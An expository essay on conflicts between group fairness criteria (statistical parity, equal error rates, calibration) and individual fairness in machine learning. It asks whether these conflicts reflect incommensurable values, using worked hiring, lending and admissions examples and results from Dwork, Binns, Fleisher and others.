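# Conflicts between fairness criteria in machine learning and whether they reflect incommensurable values

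## Fairness criteria, similarity and incommensurable values

Employers, lenders, universities and courts use machine-learning models, which make predictions from patterns in past cases, to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a place or bail. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed dozens of mathematical criteria for when such decisions are fair. Many of the criteria conflict, and there is no agreement about why. Will Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that some of the moral values involved have no common measure, so for many tasks nobody can build the similarity measure that individual fairness, a popular criterion, requires. Reuben Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, attributes the well-known conflict between these two kinds of criteria to people's differing, unstated assumptions about facts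 and justice.

Binns starts with the example of an employer who has many job applications. A model predicts from each application whether the candidate would make a good employee, and the employer interviews those with high enough predictions. The model turns out to favour men. The employer adjusts it, and as a result one man doesn't get an interview. He complains that women with very similar qualifications did.

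Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women would do well in the job. Gender is the protected attribute, usually written A, which defines the groups being compared. Y is the outcome the employer wants to predict, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would do well. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of its members with Y = 1, here 50% for men and 20% for women. R is the model's score, and Ŷ = 1 means that the employer invites the applicant.

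Deleting gender from the data would not solve the problem, because a model can use other features in its place. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which, when they wrote, had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature predicts gender poorly, but a whole browsing history contains enough of them to predict it with high accuracy.

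### Three criteria about groups

Group criteria therefore look at what comes out of the model. Each requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal across groups. The simplest is statistical parity, under which equal shares of each group get the favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Under demographic parity, if 40% of the men get an interview, 40% of the women must get one too. This requirement does not depend on who would be good at the job, so a firm could meet it by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. The women it hired would then do worse on average, and the firm would have created their bad track record through its own selection.

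Equal error rates close that loophole by bringing in the outcome. A false positive is an invitation to someone who would do badly, and a false negative is a rejection of someone who would do well. Both must be equally common in each group, among the people who could suffer or benefit from that error:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

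So if the employer invites 80% of the men who would do well and 20% of the men who would not, the same two figures must hold for women. The first equation also equalises false negative rates, since inviting 80% of those who would do well means wrongly rejecting 20%. Critics object that when base rates differ, the most accurate model will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them means worse predictions for somebody. They also object that Y may be a poor measure of merit. If "did well" means "got good reviews from biased managers", equal error rates relative to Y have little value.

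Calibration turns the question round and asks what a score means. A given score must go with the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Under calibration, if 70% of the men who score 0.7 would do well, then so would 70% of the women who score 0.7. A stricter version also requires that share to equal the score, but scores that meet the first version can be relabelled to meet the stricter one. Models trained only for accuracy are often roughly calibrated, provided they can detect group membership from the data. Calibration describes everyone who shares a score taken together, and does not give any one person's chances of doing well.

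Now suppose the employer achieves equal error rates exactly, at the 80% and 20% above.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do well | 50 | 20 |
| Invited and would do well | 40 | 16 |
| Invited and would not | 10 | 16 |
| All invited | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those invited who would do well | 80% | 50% |

Half the men but only about a third of the women get interviews, so statistical parity fails. Invited men have an 80% chance of success and invited women a 50% chance, so calibration also fails if one treats the invitation as a score with two values. Both criteria fail without anyone cheating or making an arithmetic mistake.

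### Treating like cases alike

The man in Binns's story compares himself with particular women rather than objecting to a statistic, and his complaint rests on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The maxim goes back to Aristotle, who writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels over shares arise when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the maxim a mathematical form called individual fairness. A similarity metric assigns every pair of people a number for how different they are for the task at hand, and the Lipschitz condition requires that the difference in their treatment not exceed that number.

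Aristotle points to the problem with the maxim in the same passage. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, he writes, but democrats take merit to mean the status of a free man, supporters of oligarchy take it to mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to mean excellence. Each party can treat like cases alike by its own standard and produce a different distribution. Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness. Fleisher traces it in contemporary ethics back to at least William Frankena in 1966, and cites Frederick Schauer on the version that judges face. Two cases that raise the same issue should perhaps get the same verdict, but the parties usually disagree about whether the cases are the same. Binns makes the point about protected groups. A man and a woman count as similar only if one ignores their gender, and the maxim gives no reason to ignore that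 difference but not others.

The principle of treating likes alike cannot even settle the choice between two group criteria, equal error rates and calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows this for scores that predict reoffending, and the argument also applies to hiring. If the "likes" are people who would do equally well in the job, they should have the same chance of an interview, which points to equal error rates. If they are people with the same score, they should be equally likely to do well, which is calibration. The employer in the table achieved equal error rates but not calibration.

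So someone has to decide which similarities count and how much each one counts. For a similarity metric, the second decision is harder. If two applicants differ in experience and in references, the metric must combine both differences into a single number. That requires an exchange rate, which specifies how much of one value makes up for losing a unit of another.

### Values without a common measure

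Incommensurable values have no common measure that sets a rate for exchanging amounts of one for amounts of the other. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) describes the missing measure as a cardinal scale, one whose units give the size of a difference, as those of a thermometer or a yardstick do. If pleasure and fairness are incommensurable, it makes no sense to call fairness 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or the fairness of a progressive tax three times as valuable as the pleasure of a slice of pie.

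Incomparability is different and more drastic, and it concerns options, the things that have value. Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Incomparability is always relative to a covering value, the overall consideration by which someone compares the options, such as suitability for a job. In Chang's example, two careers may be incomparable with respect to well-being but comparable with respect to economic security.

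Chang warns against concluding that values are incomparable just because they lack a common unit. A hiring panel may have no unit for weighing technical skill against kindness to colleagues and still be sure that a brilliant, kind candidate is better than a mediocre, rude one. It may also be able to rank the candidates without saying how far apart they are, or to compare them imprecisely. Derek Parfit thought that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian, which is consistent with some historians being plainly better at their work than some poets are at theirs.

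Chang uses "weak incommensurability" to mean that no single unit measures all values. This could be true even if the two values at stake in a given hiring decision share a unit. An argument against a particular similarity metric therefore has to address the values in that task, and it is not enough to observe that money cannot measure everything.

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in incompatible ways. In *Incommensurable Values*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) called values incommensurable and options incomparable. In their 2025 revision, options are "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good, and "incomparable" only if no positive relation of value holds between them at all. These two definitions differ if there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and Chang has proposed one, being "on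 a par". In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen use "formal incomparability" for cases where two things lack any covering value, like the number 54 and the colour green with respect to tastiness. Chang's usage is the safest, with "incommensurable" for values and "incomparable" for options.

This matters for fairness metrics because, of any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. An employer who gives every applicant a number for suitability has therefore ranked every pair or declared an exact tie. Fleisher applies this point to similarity metrics, whose output is also a real number. With any applicant as the reference point, one of two others must be closer to her, or both must be exactly as close. Neither kind of number can represent two options as incomparable.

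Incommensurable values can cause problems even when the options can be ranked from best to worst. The panel could number its candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the gaps between those numbers would not measure how much better one candidate is than another. The Lipschitz condition requires such a measure because it limits how differently the employer may treat two people according to how far apart they are.

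### Four kinds of conflict

When two fairness criteria pull apart, at least four different things may be going on, and one case can involve several of them.

1. No rule can satisfy both criteria. Equal error rates and calibration are the standard example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, proofs published in 2016 by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova mean that when base rates differ, only a perfectly accurate model could meet both, and real models make mistakes.

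2. Only a useless rule can satisfy both. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its good applicants who get an invitation and f the share of its unsuitable ones who do. The share of the whole group that gets an invitation is tp + f(1 − p), or f + (t − f)p. Under equal error rates t and f are the same for both groups. If p differs, statistical parity then holds only when t = f, that is, when being good at the job does nothing for one's chances. The employer can invite everyone, invite no one or draw lots. Individual fairness has a similar escape in the constant rule, which treats everyone identically. Fleisher imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant: similar people certainly get similar treatment.

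3. The criteria rest on different beliefs about facts or justice. One manager thinks the gap between 50 and 20 reflects real differences in preparation that applicants chose. Another thinks it comes from obstacles that the women did not choose, and that a fair employer should correct for them. The first will defend the raw scores and the second will want statistical parity. Binns holds that apparent conflicts between individual and group fairness are generally of this sort, and that once people settle the underlying question, either type of criterion can express the answer.

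4. The values behind the criteria have no common measure. Here people may agree on the facts and on which values matter, and have useful rules to choose from, and still find no exchange rate between what one rule gains and what another gives up.

Showing that a conflict is of one of the first three kinds does not show that it is also of the fourth. The kinds are easy to confuse, partly because Isaiah Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that cannot both be fully realised, such as justice and mercy. Chang calls this incompatibility and treats it as a separate idea. A household with $20,000 cannot buy both a $15,000 car and a $12,000 roof, though both are priced in dollars. Similarly, an employer who cannot combine statistical parity with equal error rates may still have a definite view of how many wrong rejections one percentage point of statistical parity is worth.

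Whether the criteria conflict also depends on circumstances, whereas the lack of a common measure does not. If 50 of the women would do well, as 50 of the men would, the error rates in the table yield 50 invitations and an 80% success rate for each group, and all three criteria are met. Sahlgren and Laitinen conclude that criteria that clash only because of how attributes happen to be distributed at present may still be comparable as contributions to one covering value, overall fairness.

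Disagreement about facts or justice is no better as evidence. The two managers may weigh opportunity against accuracy identically and differ only about where the gap comes from. A good study of the applicants' histories could then end the dispute. If they differ about justice, each may have an exact but different exchange rate between opportunity and accuracy. A case for the fourth kind needs an argument about the values themselves. Philosophers usually use the small-improvement argument, which holds that two options are not equally good if slightly improving one does not make it better than the other.

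## The 2012 definition of individual fairness and its conflict with equal group rates

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) illustrated their definition of individual fairness with a case from *The Wall Street Journal*. (The paper is usually dated 2012, when it appeared at a conference.) In 2010 a tracking network was sorting website visitors into 66 market segments by their browsing history, location and shopping. People in one segment, "White Picket Fences", were 25 to 44 years old, with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show a first-time visitor. Dwork and colleagues were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers.

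Dwork and colleagues divide the work between a vendor and a data owner. The vendor, here Capital One, wants to sort people for its own purposes. The data owner, here the tracking network, holds the personal data and does the sorting. Because Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor, they have the data owner enforce fairness as a hard constraint and let the vendor pursue any goal within that constraint. Capital One could keep paying for market research and would no longer have to worry about regulators.

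Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would typically impose the similarity metric, or a civil rights organisation propose it, rather than either party inventing it. They want the metric to be public and open to revision. Ideally it captures how similar two people truly are for the task; otherwise, it is the best approximation that society can agree on. They admit that justifying the availability of such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework, but point out that lenders already use credit scores and colleges already combine grades with test results. The metric has to meet only three formal conditions: distances cannot be negative, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and everyone is at distance zero from themselves.

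The metric does not determine who gets the better outcome. Two advertisers could use the same metric of creditworthiness, with one aiming its product at people with good credit and the other at people with bad credit.

### The Lipschitz condition and the linear program

A rule M gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes, for example a 70% chance of seeing the better card and a 30% chance of seeing the worse one. The chances matter. If every decision were a plain yes or no, two people's treatment could differ only by nothing or by everything, and an employer could never treat slightly different people slightly differently. The Lipschitz condition is then

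D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

Here d is the similarity metric and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Dwork and colleagues consider two versions of D. The first is the total variation distance:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over the outcomes a

With only two outcomes, total variation distance is the difference between the two people's chances, so chances of 50% and 40% are 0.1 apart, and so are chances of 11% and 1%. The alternative, D_∞, is found by dividing the larger probability by the smaller for each outcome and taking the logarithm of the largest result. It is about 0.22 for the first pair and 2.4 for the second, because in the second pair one person is eleven times as likely as the other to get the outcome.

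D_∞ also requires less careful scaling of the metric. Total variation never exceeds 1, so whoever supplies the metric has to scale it to place very different people about 1 apart. Under D_∞, the distance between two such people can go well beyond 1, which makes the constraint on that pair weak.

The vendor's wishes enter through a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the vendor of giving person x outcome a. The data owner then solves this problem:

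minimise the average over all x of Σ Mx(a) L(x, a)

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, because the unknown probabilities appear only in sums and fixed multiples. It can still be large, because a thousand people make 499,500 pairs, each with its own constraint. A solution always exists, since the constant rule satisfies every constraint. The loss function determines which of the many permitted rules the data owner uses.

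The guarantee also holds after later processing. If Capital One chooses a card based only on a visitor's segment, two similar visitors still have similar chances of seeing each card, whatever rule it uses to choose.

### Equal shares and wronged individuals

Dwork and colleagues argue that statistical parity alone is not enough, and give three examples of rules that satisfy it but are blatantly unfair to individuals.

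In one example, a firm wants the most talented people and looks for them among students of economics. The most talented people in the majority culture go into finance, while those in the minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. The firm can hire equal shares of both groups and still pick the less talented members of the minority, because it ignores group membership.

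In another case, a vendor deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, rather than through carelessness as in the earlier hiring example, so that it can later say that spending resources on the group is pointless. Dwork and colleagues had heard of a milder variant at firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews. The firms invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the ones who could compete for the job.

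In the remaining example, a vendor shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups. It picks people from the protected group who are likely to be interested and people from the other group who almost certainly are not. Nearly everyone who clicks then belongs to the protected group.

As Binns reads the paper, careless selection wrongs people who deserved the outcome because they were better qualified than someone the vendor picked to reach the required number. That complaint is about merit, but the Lipschitz condition does not require better candidates to be treated better. It limits how much treatment may differ, so a rule that slightly favoured worse candidates would pass. It does forbid arbitrary distinctions between people whom the metric rates as similar. With a suitable metric, this stops redlining, where lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. It also stops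 what the paper calls reverse tokenism, where a bank turns down one obviously well-qualified majority applicant so that it can point to that person when minority applicants complain.

Equal group rates can be unfair to individuals even when the groups are identical. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) gives a short proof using two groups, in each of which half the people have one value of a feature and half have another. For example, if the values are scores of 0.50 and 0.51 and a school admits everyone above 0.505, exactly half of each group gets in, but people whose scores differ by only 0.01 get opposite decisions. Any sharp cut-off does this to people just on either side of it, so some of the tension with individual fairness has nothing to do with groups.

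### How far apart group rates can drift

Individual fairness, for its part, does not guarantee equal group rates. To find out how unequal they can become, Dwork and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. Picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible applicants, with both piles weighing the same. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels under the similarity metric. If h(x, y) is the share of earth that goes from x to y, then

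d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

over all plans h that use up pile S and produce pile T exactly.

Now take whichever rule favours S over T the most while still meeting the Lipschitz condition, and call the resulting gap between the two groups' rates bias(S, T). With total variation as the measure of treatment, and a metric in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the theorem is

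bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T)

The two sides are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart.

The upper limit follows from the Lipschitz condition. A plan for moving the earth pairs members of S with members of T, and within each pair the condition keeps the difference in acceptance chances no larger than the distance between the two people. The difference between the group rates therefore cannot exceed the average distance over all pairs. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to show that some rule reaches the limit. For D_∞ they prove only the upper limit and leave the exact answer as an open question.

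Individual fairness therefore implies approximate statistical parity when two groups are similar under the metric, and permits but doesn't require a gap in their rates when they differ. Eva argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the definition is closely related to a group criterion called base rate tracking, which roughly requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates.

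### An example with four applicants

Suppose group A has two applicants with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and group B has two with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The distance between any two people is the difference between their scores. Turning A's score distribution into B's requires raising each score by 0.4, so the earth mover's distance between the groups is 0.4. Under individual fairness, B's acceptance rate can therefore be at most 0.4 higher than A's. Accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score reaches this limit, with acceptance rates of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

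An employer who wants statistical parity might instead select the top scorer in each group. This selects half of each group, but it accepts the applicant who scored 0.4 and rejects the one who scored 0.6. Their treatment differs by 1, although the distance between them is 0.2.

A rule can still satisfy both criteria. Any rule that gives every applicant the same chance, such as a coin toss, does so, but it ignores the scores. To see how much usefulness could be lost, suppose that each score is the applicant's probability of doing well in the job and that the employer fills two places on average.

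| Rule | Chance for 0.2 (A) | Chance for 0.4 (A) | Chance for 0.6 (B) | Chance for 0.8 (B) | Gap between group rates | Lipschitz condition | Expected good hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest scorers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | broken | 1.40 |
| Top scorer of each group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | broken | 1.20 |
| Chance equal to score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | met | 1.20 |
| Best rule meeting both criteria | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | met | 1.04 |
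| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | met | 1.00 |

Using the scores without constraints yields 0.4 more good hires than tossing a coin. Imposing either criterion alone removes half of that gain, and imposing both removes nine tenths. Other rules besides the constant rule satisfy both criteria, but the best of them is barely more useful here.

These losses depend on the scale of the metric. Multiplying every distance by five puts every pair of applicants at least 1 apart, so every rule in the table meets the Lipschitz condition, including the one that takes the top scorer of each group. The applicants are the same, but a difference in score counts for more, so whoever sets the scale also decides how severe the conflict is.

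### Affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues discuss a case in which the groups are far apart. In a version with 1,000 people, 100 belong to a protected group S. A metric based on credit scores splits the population into two clusters, and people in the same cluster are nearly identical for the purpose of lending. The low-score cluster contains 90 members of S and 90 other people, while the high-score cluster contains 10 members of S and 810 others. A lender advertises a better loan to the high-score cluster.

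The Lipschitz condition allows this, although 90% of the others see the better loan and only 10% of S do. Statistical parity requires these rates to be equal. Let q be the chance of seeing the better loan in the low-score cluster and r the chance in the high-score cluster. The rate is 0.9q + 0.1r for S and 0.1q + 0.9r for everyone else. These are equal only if q = r, so everyone must have the same chance of seeing the better loan, regardless of credit score. Dwork and colleagues reach the same result and remark that it is fair but ignores the vendor's loss function.

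Leaving out statistical parity is also dangerous. A vendor hostile to S could replace the weaker loan offer with a message designed to drive customers away. The vendor would lose 90% of S and only 10% of everybody else while still satisfying the Lipschitz condition.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes requiring statistical parity and keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxing it between groups.

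1. Match each member of S to people outside S, by probabilities. The matches must spread S evenly over the rest of the population, cover as little total distance as possible, and give similar members of S similar matches.
2. Solve the linear program for the people outside S only, with a loss function that also counts the effect on the members of S matched to them.
3. Give each member of S the average treatment of his or her matches.

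The result satisfies statistical parity up to an error that the data owner chooses. The Lipschitz condition holds exactly within each group but can fail between groups, where the average violation is no larger than the average distance covered by the matching.

They relax the condition only there, for two reasons. Preferential treatment by definition treats members of S differently from other people, and distances between members of different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that machine learning could help build the metric within each group, while comparisons across groups may need human insight. A different remedy is to correct the metric itself, as some colleges do when they add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. The paper leaves the case of several overlapping protected groups to future work.

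### The most useful rules break the condition

Constant rules and coin tosses reconcile the two criteria too easily. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, exclude them by considering only the most accurate rules. They study numerical predictions, such as a student's expected grades. Among the adjustments that achieve statistical parity, they choose the one that changes the original predictions least, measured by squared differences.

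This adjustment averages predictions across groups at each rank. If the four scores above are the original predictions and the groups are equally large, the lower scorers of the two groups, at 0.2 and 0.6, both move to 0.4. The higher scorers, at 0.4 and 0.8, both move to 0.6. People with the same position in their own group get the same prediction. Xu and Strohmer call this kind of similarity relative, and contrast it with the absolute similarity of individual fairness, which depends on a person's position in the whole population.

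The new predictions for these four people happen to meet the Lipschitz condition, but the same adjustment can violate it for others. It adds 0.2 to predictions in group A and subtracts 0.2 in group B. If two newcomers, one from each group, both have an original prediction of 0.5, their new predictions are 0.7 and 0.3. The distance between the two people is zero, so the condition requires equal predictions whatever the Lipschitz constant, but theirs differ by 0.4.

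Xu and Strohmer prove that this happens in general. Unless the original predictions already satisfy statistical parity, the best adjustment breaks the Lipschitz condition, even if all distances are multiplied by an arbitrarily large constant. The proof assumes only mild conditions, chiefly that the rule must handle any original prediction from any group. Partial adjustments also break the Lipschitz condition at every useful point on the Pareto frontier, the set of rules whose group gap cannot be reduced further without losing accuracy. Adding random noise that averages out to zero does not make the best adjustment satisfy the condition either.

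They then try a looser condition, under which people less than ε apart must receive predictions less than δ apart, so people with equal scores can get somewhat different predictions. The full adjustment is sure to pass if its largest change is at most (δ − ε)/2. The largest change in the example is 0.2, so the adjustment is sure to pass if δ exceeds ε by at least 0.4. If the law allowed δ to exceed ε by only 0.2, the employer could make half the adjustment and close half the gap.

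The proof uses a metric that puts two people with the same original prediction at distance zero, regardless of their group. Someone who thinks a prediction of 0.5 understates the ability of people in A, but not of people in B, would reject that metric and therefore the conclusion that the newcomers are treated unequally. Binns's diagnosis fits this part of the dispute well, because the parties disagree about what the scores mean.

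The conflict is sharper for yes-or-no decisions. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the best compromises between a decision-maker's utility and a wide range of group criteria are cut-offs on people's probability of success, with a separate cut-off for each group. Both features conflict with individual fairness, because a cut-off separates near-identical people and separate cut-offs treat equally promising people differently by group. Under some group criteria, the best compromises include upper limits on the probability of success, so the decision-maker prefers people who are less likely to succeed.

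*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) overstates what this kind of theory shows when it says that the two types of fairness are incompatible except in trivial cases. Xu and Strohmer's theorems concern optimal rules, and the fourth rule in the table satisfies both criteria without being constant.

### What the trade-off costs in practice

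Results on real data look more encouraging than the theory. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link people in a network and make the predictions for linked people more similar. They measure group fairness by the difference in favourable-decision rates. For individual fairness they mainly use consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the average for that person's five nearest neighbours. On a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit customers, with people over 25 as the privileged group, their method improved both measures by 33% with a 2% loss of accuracy. With the same loss, they could have improved the group measure alone by nearly 50%.

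The averages over three datasets are more modest. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared five versions of their method with logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The version that links each person to their nearest neighbours lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, cut the gap between group rates by about 13 points and improved consistency by 4.5. Two versions combined links between neighbours with links across the whole population to pursue both kinds of fairness at once. One barely changed the group gap, and the other widened it by roughly 6 points.

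Links between neighbours did more for group fairness than links designed for it. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain that the nearest neighbours often included members of both groups, so smoothing over neighbours also smoothed over groups. One would expect this from the earth mover's theorem when groups overlap. The gain should disappear where people's neighbours mostly come from their own group.

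Consistency is also much easier to satisfy than the Lipschitz condition. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of a loan, and of their two equally close neighbours, one has no chance and the other is certain to get one. The neighbours' average is 50%, so consistency is perfect for that person, even though they are treated very differently from each neighbour. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also computed a measure based on the Lipschitz condition itself, and their methods hardly changed it. The German figures therefore show that a weak form of individual fairness is easy to combine with statistical parity on that dataset, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to combine the 2012 definition with parity.

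Zhao and Ng (2026) deliberately choose the weaker form in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*. They argue that if every pair has to pass, a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a whole model. They compare each person with an average of nearby people in which closer neighbours count for more. A large difference identifies an individual who may have a complaint, whereas the Lipschitz condition identifies only pairs. Zhao and Ng acknowledge that differences can cancel out, as in the loan example, and that a person with no neighbours gets a perfect score because there is nobody to compare them with. They also note that a person's score can change when the comparison population changes, even if the prediction for that person stays the same.

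*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) expresses both criteria as forms of stability. Individual fairness means that a prediction changes little when a person's features change little. Statistical parity means that the overall rate of favourable decisions stays the same when the mix of groups changes. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other receive favourable decisions, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population rises from zero to 100%. The two criteria still conflict, because a model can be stable in one way and unstable in the other. The training method that the paper derives from this approach enforces only group criteria.

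Most methods that do pursue both kinds of fairness add penalties to the model's training objective. In the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues the general form is

prediction loss + λ_GF × group unfairness + λ_IF × individual unfairness

The two weights, λ_GF and λ_IF, set an exchange rate between group and individual unfairness. If λ_GF is twice λ_IF, one unit of group unfairness counts as much as two units of individual unfairness. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose their final models by subtracting the group gap and the inconsistency from accuracy, so a percentage point of each counted equally. They give no moral argument for that rate, which is not unusual. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found limited guidance in the literature on how to choose such settings or fit them to legal and social constraints. The evidence on the effects of these choices is also narrow, since 13 of the 16 works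 they tabulate use at least one of the same three datasets, which cover German credit, American incomes and reoffending.

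## College admissions with raw and adjusted test scores

Two applications of individual fairness to the same task can conflict if they use different similarity metrics. Binns gives the example of a college that admits students partly on their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test scored from 400 to 1600. Applicants from group A score lower on average than applicants from group B. If the admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers A applicants' scores by 100 points on average, it can treat an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. A panel that attributes the gap to personal choices, such as how hard people study, would leave the scores unadjusted.

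The raw metric compares scores at face value. The adjusted metric adds 100 points to every score from A before comparing. If s is a person's score and a is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, then, measured in points,

d_raw(x, y) = |s_x − s_y|

d_adj(x, y) = |(s_x + 100a_x) − (s_y + 100a_y)|

Dividing both by 1,200 puts the lowest and highest scores in a group at distance 1.

### Imposing both metrics

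A college that cannot choose between the two metrics might require its rule to meet the Lipschitz condition under both, but this compromise quickly causes problems. Let 1500A denote an applicant from A who scored 1500.

1. The adjusted metric puts 1500A and 1600B at distance zero, so they must have the same chance of a place.
2. The raw metric puts 1600B and 1600A at distance zero, so they must have the same chance too.
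3. Therefore 1500A and 1600A must have the same chance, although both metrics put them 100 points apart.

Neither side wanted this result. The same steps link 1400A to 1500B and 1500B to 1500A, and so on down the scale. If both groups have applicants at every score, everyone whose score is a multiple of 100 must have the same chance of admission.

The college can still give a 1550 a different chance of admission from a 1500, but only by 50 points' worth, or about 4 percentage points. Since 1500 and 1600 get the same chance, 1550 must differ from 1600 by the same amount, so the rule would depend on the last two digits of the score. If the college also insists that a higher score never hurts an applicant, everyone between 1500 and 1600 must get the same chance as well, which leaves only the constant rule.

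The same thing can happen with any two metrics, d₁ and d₂. A rule that satisfies both must keep the difference in treatment below the smaller of the two distances for every pair:

m(x, y) = min(d₁(x, y), d₂(x, y))

This m may not be a metric itself. Fleisher notes that most work on individual fairness requires a similarity metric to obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Here the direct route from 1500A to 1600A is 100 points long and the detour through 1600B has length zero. The distance that really limits the rule is the length of the shortest path:

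d*(x, y) = the smallest value of m(x, z₁) + m(z₁, z₂) + … + m(zₙ, y), over all chains of people from x to y

A rule satisfies both metrics exactly when it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for d*. If a rule satisfies both metrics, the differences in treatment along any chain from x to y add up to no more than the sum of the m's. Since D, the measure of treatment, obeys the triangle inequality, D(Mx, My) is also no larger than that sum. This holds for the shortest chain, so D(Mx, My) is at most d*(x, y). Conversely, the single step from x to y is a chain, so d* is never larger than m, and a rule that satisfies the condition for d* satisfies both metrics.

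A smaller disagreement can rule out more differences in treatment. Suppose two panel members both want to adjust the scores, but one estimates the disadvantage at 100 points and the other at 90. Then 1600B must get the same treatment as both 1500A and 1510A, so 1500A and 1510A must be treated alike. Since scores come in steps of 10, the same reasoning applies across the scale, and nearly all the applicants must be treated alike. The only exceptions are the highest scorers in A and the lowest in B, who have no counterparts in the other group.

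The problem comes from treating an estimated equivalence as exact. If both sides admit that comparisons across groups are uncertain, they can add 50 points to every distance between an A applicant and a B applicant. The path from 1500A through 1600B to 1600A is then 100 points long, so it is no longer shorter than the direct path. A rule that adds 50 points to A's scores now satisfies both metrics. The college can therefore compromise between the raw and adjusted metrics, unless it enforces both exactly, which leaves only useless rules. Whether 50 points is a fair compromise depends on why the scores differ and what the college should do about it.

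### Ability, test scores and two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates what a college wants to know about applicants from what it can measure. The construct space contains the features the college wants to use, such as intelligence or grit (roughly, perseverance towards a goal), and the true distances between applicants. The observed space contains the data it has on file, such as SAT scores, school grades and answers to a survey about grit. The decision space contains the outcomes. The college wants to treat applicants according to the construct space, but its decision rule can only start from the observed space.

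On this account, the distance in the Lipschitz condition is measured in the construct space, which nobody can observe. The college therefore needs an assumption to apply the condition, and Friedler and colleagues describe two.

"What you see is what you get" means that distances between people in the observed space match their true distances, up to a small error. In admissions, it means that some combination of grades and test scores correctly compares applicants' ability. "We're all equal" means that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so a gap in SAT scores between groups does not reflect a gap in ability. For a single quality, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states the first assumption as Y′ = Y and the second as Y′ being statistically independent of Z, where Y′ is the true value, Y is the recorded value and Z is the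 person's group.

People who reject "what you see is what you get" usually suspect structural bias, which Friedler and colleagues define as measurement that distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that SAT verbal questions worked differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of that group's ability. Random noise that affects everyone is a different problem, which ordinary statistical methods can handle.

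Friedler and colleagues then prove which kind of rule suits which assumption. If measured distances are nearly right, a rule that preserves them will treat truly similar people similarly. The errors add up, so if measurement changes any distance by at most 10 points and the rule changes it by at most another 5, the total error is at most 15. If the groups are truly equal, a rule that gives them the same distribution of decisions avoids discriminating between them, however badly the test distorts their scores.

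A rule that follows the scores carries any structural bias into the decisions. But if groups really differ in the relevant ability, a rule that equalises decisions between them disadvantages the group that does better.

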